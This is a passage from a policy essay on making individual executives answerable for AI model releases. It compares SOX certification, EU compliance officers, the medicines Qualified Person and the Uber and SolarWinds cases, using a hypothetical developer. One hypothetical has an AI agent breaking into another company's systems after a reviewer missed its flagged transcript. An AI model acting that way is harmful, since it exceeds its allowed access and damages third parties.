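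The case is usually described as a failure of the new law, and it was a poor start for the law as a criminal deterrent. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Scrushy knew, and the company's hierarchy left room for doubt. California's abandoned plan for an oath in SB 1047 would have met the same obstacle. In 2009, a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.88 billion.

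The certificate did have some effect inside HealthSouth, however. Weston Smith, the finance chief in August 2002, testified that he at first refused to sign the accounts because of the new penalties. He eventually signed, but went to the authorities the following March and later served time in prison. So the threat worked, after seven months, on someone who knew about the fraud and was frightened. This is only one case, and Smith had reasons to present himself well.

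An AI executive could use Scrushy's defence and claim that the testing team, or the agents that analysed the tests, misled them. Agents leave transcripts, which might make it easier to establish what the executive received than it was in Scrushy's case, with five witnesses who had all made deals. But they would not prove that the executive had read it.

The Act also has a milder penalty that avoids this problem. Under section 304, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the SEC can make the chief executive and finance chief repay the bonuses they received and their profits from selling company shares in the year after the false report, even if they did nothing wrong. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud. An AI company could write a similar rule into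 its executives' contracts. If Halden had to withdraw a safety report because someone had suppressed a test, its chief executive would lose that year's bonus whether or not anyone could prove what they knew. The rule would give the chief executive a reason to ask about suppressed tests, but also a reason to avoid correcting the report.

### Protected officers for devices and data

Some EU laws also require organisations to appoint a responsible person, but focus more on protecting that person than on penalising them. The Medical Devices Regulation requires every manufacturer to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, including public authorities and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale.

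| | Person responsible for regulatory compliance | Data protection officer |
|---|---|---|
| Required expertise | A relevant degree and a year's experience with device regulation or quality systems, or four years' experience without the degree | Expert knowledge of data protection law and practice |
| Main tasks | Ensure that the company checks devices before release, keeps its technical file up to date, monitors devices in use and reports incidents | Advise the company, monitor its compliance and deal with the regulator |
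| Protection | The company may not put the person at a disadvantage for doing the job properly | The company may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, or give instructions on how to do it |
| Access to the top | The regulation does not specify any | Reports directly to the highest level of management |

Neither the data protection officer nor the responsible person under the device regulation is a decision owner. A data protection officer can warn that a new product is unlawful, but the company decides whether to launch it and pays any fine. The device regulation comes closer to a sign-off, since the responsible person must ensure that each device is checked under the quality system before it leaves the factory. But it does not require that person to sign every release.

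The requirement that data protection officers be independent has some legal force. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so had to supervise his own work. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that an officer may not hold another post in which they decide why and how the company uses personal data. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might fail a similar test, because the officer approves some decisions about models and also receives complaints about breaches of the scaling policy.

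Protection from dismissal has a gap, because an employer who dislikes an officer's advice can usually find some other reason to dismiss them. German law narrows the gap by allowing dismissal only for a serious cause, and the Court of Justice accepted this in 2022. But this protection also makes bad officers harder to remove.

No study seems to have established that either role reduces injuries from devices or misuse of data. There is some evidence on how seriously companies take the data role. In 2023 privacy regulators in 25 European countries surveyed organisations and their data protection officers, and received more than 17,000 replies. Many officers said they lacked time or staff, and some did not report regularly to top management, although the law requires it. The true position could be worse, because officers and employers were describing themselves and the most overworked officers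 may not have had time to reply.

For an AI developer, this kind of protection would suit the challenger better than the decision owner. Petra Nowak could have raised her objection more safely if Halden could not lawfully penalise her for it and had to let her take it to the board. The expertise rule would be harder to copy, because an AI developer has no equivalent of the thousands of regulatory specialists a device maker can recruit from.

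### The Qualified Person

A drug maker in the EU cannot sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person has certified it. The requirement dates from the 1970s and is now in the EU's 2001 directive on medicines. The Qualified Person must record the certification in a register that inspectors can read before the batch is released.

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 tablets that should each contain 500 milligrams of paracetamol. When the regulator authorised the drug, it approved a specification, which lists the tests that every batch must pass and the limits for each. One limit might be that the tablets contain between 475 and 525 milligrams. A laboratory tests a sample, and the factory records every step of production. The Qualified Person then checks that the results are within the limits, that the factory used the approved ingredients and process, and that somebody has investigated anything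 unusual.

If the sample averages 470 milligrams, the Qualified Person cannot certify the batch, whatever the sales department has promised. If the tablets pass but a mixing machine ran for ten minutes too long, the Qualified Person can certify the batch after judging whether the deviation could have affected its quality. They may rely on colleagues for the detailed work, as Abarca relied on SABIS, but EU guidance requires them to have continuing grounds for that reliance.

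The law also controls who can do the job. A Qualified Person normally needs a university degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine, and two years' practical experience of testing and analysing medicines. A national authority can suspend one who neglects their duties, which threatens their career as well as their current post. This gives them a professional reason to refuse a bad batch, and a company's own head of safety may have no such reason. But the manufacturer pays them, and the 2001 directive lacks the protection from dismissal that the GDPR gives data protection officers.

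Many people believe that Europe's Qualified Person system keeps bad medicine off the market, but measurements of its effect are hard to find. In the United States, which has no Qualified Person, a factory's quality unit approves or rejects each batch, and no particular individual needs the European qualifications. Comparing defective batches under the two systems would be useful, but nobody seems to have done it convincingly, and differences in reporting would make it difficult. The case for the Qualified Person is based on long use and on the sensible idea that a specialist with a career at stake will read the file.

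Even a conscientious Qualified Person can only test for known problems. In 2007 and 2008, supplies of the blood thinner heparin contained a cheap substance that behaved like heparin in the standard tests, so contaminated batches passed and reached patients in the United States and Europe. American authorities received reports of dozens of deaths. Investigators found the substance only with more sensitive methods, which regulators then added to the specification.

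### A batch has a specification

Heparin was an exception among medicines, but a frontier model is always in roughly the same position, because no authority has approved a list of tests that would show it to be safe. Halden set its limit of 2 in 100 itself.

| | A batch of tablets | Halden's model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | The drug regulator approves them in advance | Halden chooses them, and can change them |
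| What a sample can show | Tablets from one mixture are much alike, so a few can stand for the rest | A hundred requests stand only for the requests that testers thought of |
| What changes after release | Very little before the expiry date | Users connect the model to new tools and find new ways to misuse it |
| What happens if the signer was wrong | The company recalls the unused tablets | The company can withdraw the model only if it has kept the weights to itself |

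A Qualified Person decides whether a product meets a standard that somebody else is responsible for. Lind has to judge the standard as well. When she signed for the release at 1 failure in 100, she accepted that the model met the limit and that the limit, the requests and the sample size were good enough. Nowak challenged the second judgement. A degree and two years' experience would have helped Lind make that judgement only a little, because specialists disagree about it too.

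In medicines, the nearest equivalent to releasing a new model is the authorisation of a new drug. The company has to submit clinical trials, and a public authority decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks and sets the drug's specification. The Qualified Person's work begins only after that. If a law created a Qualified Person for AI but no equivalent authority, one employee would have to do the work of both.

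This kind of certification still fits some decisions at an AI company. Between major releases, a developer changes its models, filters and monitoring many times, and it could check each change against a fixed list. A qualified person at Halden could certify that the version going to customers is the one the testers examined, that it passed every required test, that the misuse filter is on, and that someone has investigated any departure from the procedure. These points have definite answers, and a hurried engineer can easily get one wrong.

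## Can one person fairly answer for a decision made by many?

A Qualified Person who certifies the wrong version of a model has made their own mistake. Mara Lind's decision to release Halden's model is harder to judge because it rested on the work of many colleagues and agents, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. It seems fair to make her answer for what she knew, asked and decided. It would be unfair to treat her as the sole cause of the attack on the hospital, but after a disaster the public, and sometimes prosecutors, may want one culprit.

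### The nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how people blame an accident on a human who had little control over the automated system that failed. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

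Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down as designed, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. That tank was still full, so they concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

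Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made errors, but managers had known about the blockages for weeks and kept the reactor running, and engineers had designed a control room that gave the operators misleading information. Elish criticizes the coverage for singling out the people with the least control.

She also discusses the self-driving car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 while Uber was testing it. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been looking away from the road. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

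At an AI developer, the person closest to a failure may be a junior employee who reads the transcripts that monitors have flagged. Suppose a reviewer at Halden, who reads 50 transcripts a week, marks one as harmless, and the agent in it later breaks into another company's systems. The reviewer's name is on the record, but the names of the people who set the filters and decided to hire only one reviewer may not be. Lind's position is different because she could refuse a release and once did.

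### Responsibility without power

A compliance officer can become a crumple zone too, if they are responsible for keeping the company within the law but the sales department decides what the company does. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American money-transfer company. Fraudsters used its outlets to collect money from their victims. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crime unit sought $1 million from Haider personally. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

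The Treasury argued that Haider had the authority to close suspicious outlets and did not use it, which is a reasonable basis for a penalty. If he had only been able to recommend closures, the same penalty would have punished him for other people's decisions. Laws that require an AI developer to name a responsible person, without giving that person any power, make that outcome more likely.

### The security chiefs of Uber and SolarWinds

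Joseph Sullivan became Uber's chief security officer in 2015, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection regulator, was investigating an earlier data breach. In November 2016, ten days after testifying to the FTC under oath, he learned that hackers had broken in again. They had copied about 57 million user and driver records, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* from the U.S. Attorney's Office.

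According to the federal appeals court's judgment in *USA v. Sullivan* (Ninth Circuit, 2025), Uber then paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that presented the theft as authorised research. Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed it, but did not tell Uber's general counsel or the FTC. A year later he misled Kalanick's successor, who found out the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

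A jury convicted Sullivan in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) describes him as probably the first security executive to face criminal charges for mishandling a breach. Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, community service and a $50,000 fine. The appeals court upheld the conviction, and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

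Sullivan argued that he had no personal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not need to decide that, because Uber had such a duty and the judges had no doubt that the jury would have convicted him for causing Uber to break it. Executives at AI developers therefore already face personal criminal risk if they deliberately hide something from a federal investigation, even though no AI law names them.

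Sullivan had a great deal of control over the cover-up, so he was not a crumple zone in Elish's sense. The unfairness was that Kalanick and Uber were not prosecuted. The judge called Kalanick "at least as culpable" and asked why he had not faced charges, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. Uber avoided prosecution through an agreement that credited, among other things, its cooperation in the case against Sullivan. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Uber Enters Non-Prosecution Agreement Related to 2016 Data Breach* also notes that the company had paid $148 million to settle with the states.

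The case against Timothy Brown, the security chief of the software company SolarWinds, ended differently. In 2020 the company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors about security. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. SolarWinds Update*, a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, finding that the SEC's claims about the company's disclosures of the hack relied on "hindsight and speculation." The judge let fraud claims against both defendants proceed over an earlier security statement on the company's website.

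The SEC dropped those claims too on 20 November 2025, and it cannot bring them again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) states that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. He kept his job, and in Bloomberg Government's *SolarWinds Security Chief Wants More Clarity for Cyber Execs* he credits the company with supporting him. But an accusation can be a severe punishment even if it comes to nothing. Brown faced the case for two years, and his lawyers at Latham & Watkins say he had a heart attack on the day he learned of the charges.

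### Refusing the job, or refusing everything

Before Sullivan's sentencing, the judge received 186 letters, many defending him. Some security chiefs feared going to prison for doing their jobs, and Quartz reports a worry that a prison sentence would discourage people from taking such posts. The judge replied that the writers did not seem to understand the facts, because Sullivan's crime was concealment, not a difficult decision about a breach. He was right about the case, but people decide whether to take a job based on the risk they perceive. Nobody seems to have measured how many people turned down security posts because of that perceived risk.

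The SolarWinds case raised a different fear, that people would stop writing down weaknesses. The SEC had quoted Brown's internal presentations about poor security. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders thought this approach would cause honest risk assessments to be used against the people who wrote them. At Halden, Petra Nowak's warning about the small test is useful only because she wrote it down and Lind answered in writing. If Lind expected a prosecutor to read the exchange with hindsight, she might prefer to discuss the warning by telephone.

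People who do accept the job may become too cautious. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Some extra caution may be welcome for a frontier model, but the easiest choice to defend is not always the safest. For example, an approver might delay an update that fixes a dangerous fault, because they would be held responsible for problems with the update but not for leaving the old version in use.

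### Who pays when the company pays?

One argument for personal penalties is that fining a company can miss the executive who gained from rushing a launch. Shareholders pay the fine, though most of them had no say in the launch. The executive may have received a bonus for launching early and moved to another company before the fine arrives.

In a 1993 article, the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell asked whether employees need penalties of their own if their company already pays for the harm it causes. A company that pays the full cost has good reason to supervise its staff and punish carelessness. But its harshest punishment is usually dismissal, which an employee might risk for a large enough gain. The state can impose heavier fines or imprison people, so personal penalties can help where the company's own discipline is too weak.

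This argument assumes that the company pays for all the harm. If the law limits a developer's fine to $1 million, the company may profit from a breach and have no reason to discipline the executive responsible, and might even reward them. A personal penalty then has to counteract the employer's incentives, which is much harder than adding to them.

The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's work on gatekeepers (1986) offers another reason to penalise individuals. A gatekeeper is someone who can prevent wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate, such as an auditor who will not sign false accounts. Gatekeepers usually gain less from the wrongdoing than the wrongdoer does, so a smaller penalty can make them refuse. This works only if the refusal stops the wrongdoing, the wrongdoer cannot find a more compliant gatekeeper, and detecting the problem does not cost too much. A compliance officer who can only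 advise does not meet the first condition. The auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 may not meet the second, because the developer can choose a different auditor the following year.

The same difference in incentives explains why gatekeepers may refuse too much. Suppose Lind earns no bonus for a release and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that approving one will cost her a $1.5 million fine. Each approval then carries an expected loss of $30,000, so on money alone she should reject every model, however useful. Penalising only careless approvals, rather than any approval that ends badly, would reduce this problem because she could lower her risk by checking properly.

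### The price of an early launch

A penalty deters someone who thinks only about money if its size multiplied by its probability exceeds their gain from the breach. The penalties in California's SB 53 fall well short of that. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, and the law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a developer at that threshold, the maximum is 0.2 per cent of revenue, equivalent to a $200 fine for someone who earns $100,000.

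Suppose Halden is just over the threshold, and its published framework promises a test with a thousand requests before every release. The chief executive skips the test and launches three weeks early. Halden makes an extra $4 million in profit, and the chief executive gets a $200,000 bonus for meeting the launch date. If there is a 25 per cent chance that California will find out and impose the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $250,000, a sixteenth of the extra profit. Even if the fine were certain, the breach would still be profitable.

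To deter Halden at that chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $16 million, which is close to the EU's maximum for a company of this size. California's fines could reach that figure only if a court counted the early launch as at least 17 separate violations. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat offence gives an expected fine of $750,000. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost Halden much more than any of these fines, but only if outsiders learned about the missing test.

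Now suppose a new law also allowed a court to fine the chief executive $1.5 million personally. The chance of this fine would be lower, say 20 per cent, because the state would have to prove what the chief executive knew.

| Who pays | Gain from launching early | Amount they would pay | Chance of paying | Expected cost | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halden, under California's maximum | $4 million | $1 million | 25% | $250,000 | No |
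| The chief executive, with no help | $200,000 | $1.5 million | 20% | $300,000 | Yes |
| The chief executive, if Halden or an insurer pays 80% | $200,000 | $300,000 | 20% | $60,000 | No |

The personal fine works because the chief executive's gain is so much smaller than Halden's. It stops working if somebody else pays more than a third of it, because the chief executive's expected cost then falls below $200,000. If Halden pays 80 per cent of it, the reimbursement acts mainly as an addition to the company's fine, raising Halden's expected cost by $240,000, to $490,000, which is still far below $4 million.

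Many American AI companies are incorporated in Delaware, which allows a company to reimburse an officer's fines if the officer acted in good faith, with stricter conditions in criminal cases. Delaware also lets companies buy insurance for their officers that covers more than the company itself could reimburse, although policies often exclude fines and proven fraud. An AI law could copy Britain's ban on banks paying their managers' fines and extend the ban to insurance. It could still let employers pay for lawyers, because otherwise only rich people could afford the risk of being wrongly accused.

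A company could still attract candidates by offering a higher salary. Unlike reimbursement, the extra salary would not weaken the deterrent, because the chief executive would receive it whether or not they skipped the test. Halden also cannot serve a prison sentence or an industry ban for someone, though it could reduce the financial harm of a ban with generous severance pay.

### Five ways to make it fairer

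Judging the process instead of the outcome would best protect an honest signer from blame in hindsight. Under the rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, Lind would probably be safe even though criminals later misused the model. That should make able people more willing to take the job and to approve a good release. But the rule also rewards good record-keeping, and someone still has to decide what counts as reasonable steps. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that it would reduce excessive caution but not eliminate it.

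Uber's case shows why a company should separate the decision owner from the compliance officer. Sullivan, who ran Uber's security, also became deputy general counsel in August 2016, and the Ninth Circuit notes that he supervised at least two of the company's official statements to the FTC about that security. A separate officer supervising those statements would have had less to hide. Separation also makes it harder to blame the compliance officer for a launch that somebody else ordered. But it does not give that officer any power, and a decision owner can still claim that compliance raised no objection.

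The most direct way to address the moral crumple zone is to match each person's duties to their power and budget. Before Halden makes anyone responsible for a risk, it could write down what that person can stop, whom they can hire and how much they can spend. The transcript reviewer would answer for careless reading, and the executive who set the filters and refused to hire more staff would answer for the transcripts nobody read. This would tend to shift responsibility to more senior people. Prosecutors might still not charge the most senior person, as happened with Kalanick, and even a powerful executive may not know which choices agents made months earlier.

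Protecting people who object makes the decision owner more likely to hear the truth. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. Gluck points out that the protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent. Nowak would probably qualify, but an accountant who noticed that Halden had never paid for the promised test might not. The danger must also be specific and substantial and come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A complaint that the test was too small might not be protected unless Halden's framework had promised a larger one. Even a protected objection does not stop a release, so the decision owner's incentives stay the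 same.

Keeping the company liable as well prevents it from ending the matter by sacrificing an employee. It also gives victims someone who can pay. Sullivan's $50,000 fine was about one three-thousandth of what Uber paid the states. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposed a model law that would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm without victims having to prove negligence. A developer could not escape by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or by making its business customers cover the cost. (The ban on such contracts protects other businesses. It is not aimed at a company that reimburses its own executives.)

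Company liability does not answer the original objection, because shareholders pay and the decision-maker may already have left. It is also limited by what the company is worth, which matters more for AI than for most products. If Halden is worth $5 billion and its model causes $50 billion of damage, Halden can lose only $5 billion, so the other $45 billion gives it no financial reason to be careful. Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Very few executives could pay a fine large enough to make up the difference, but the threat of prison does not depend on their wealth.
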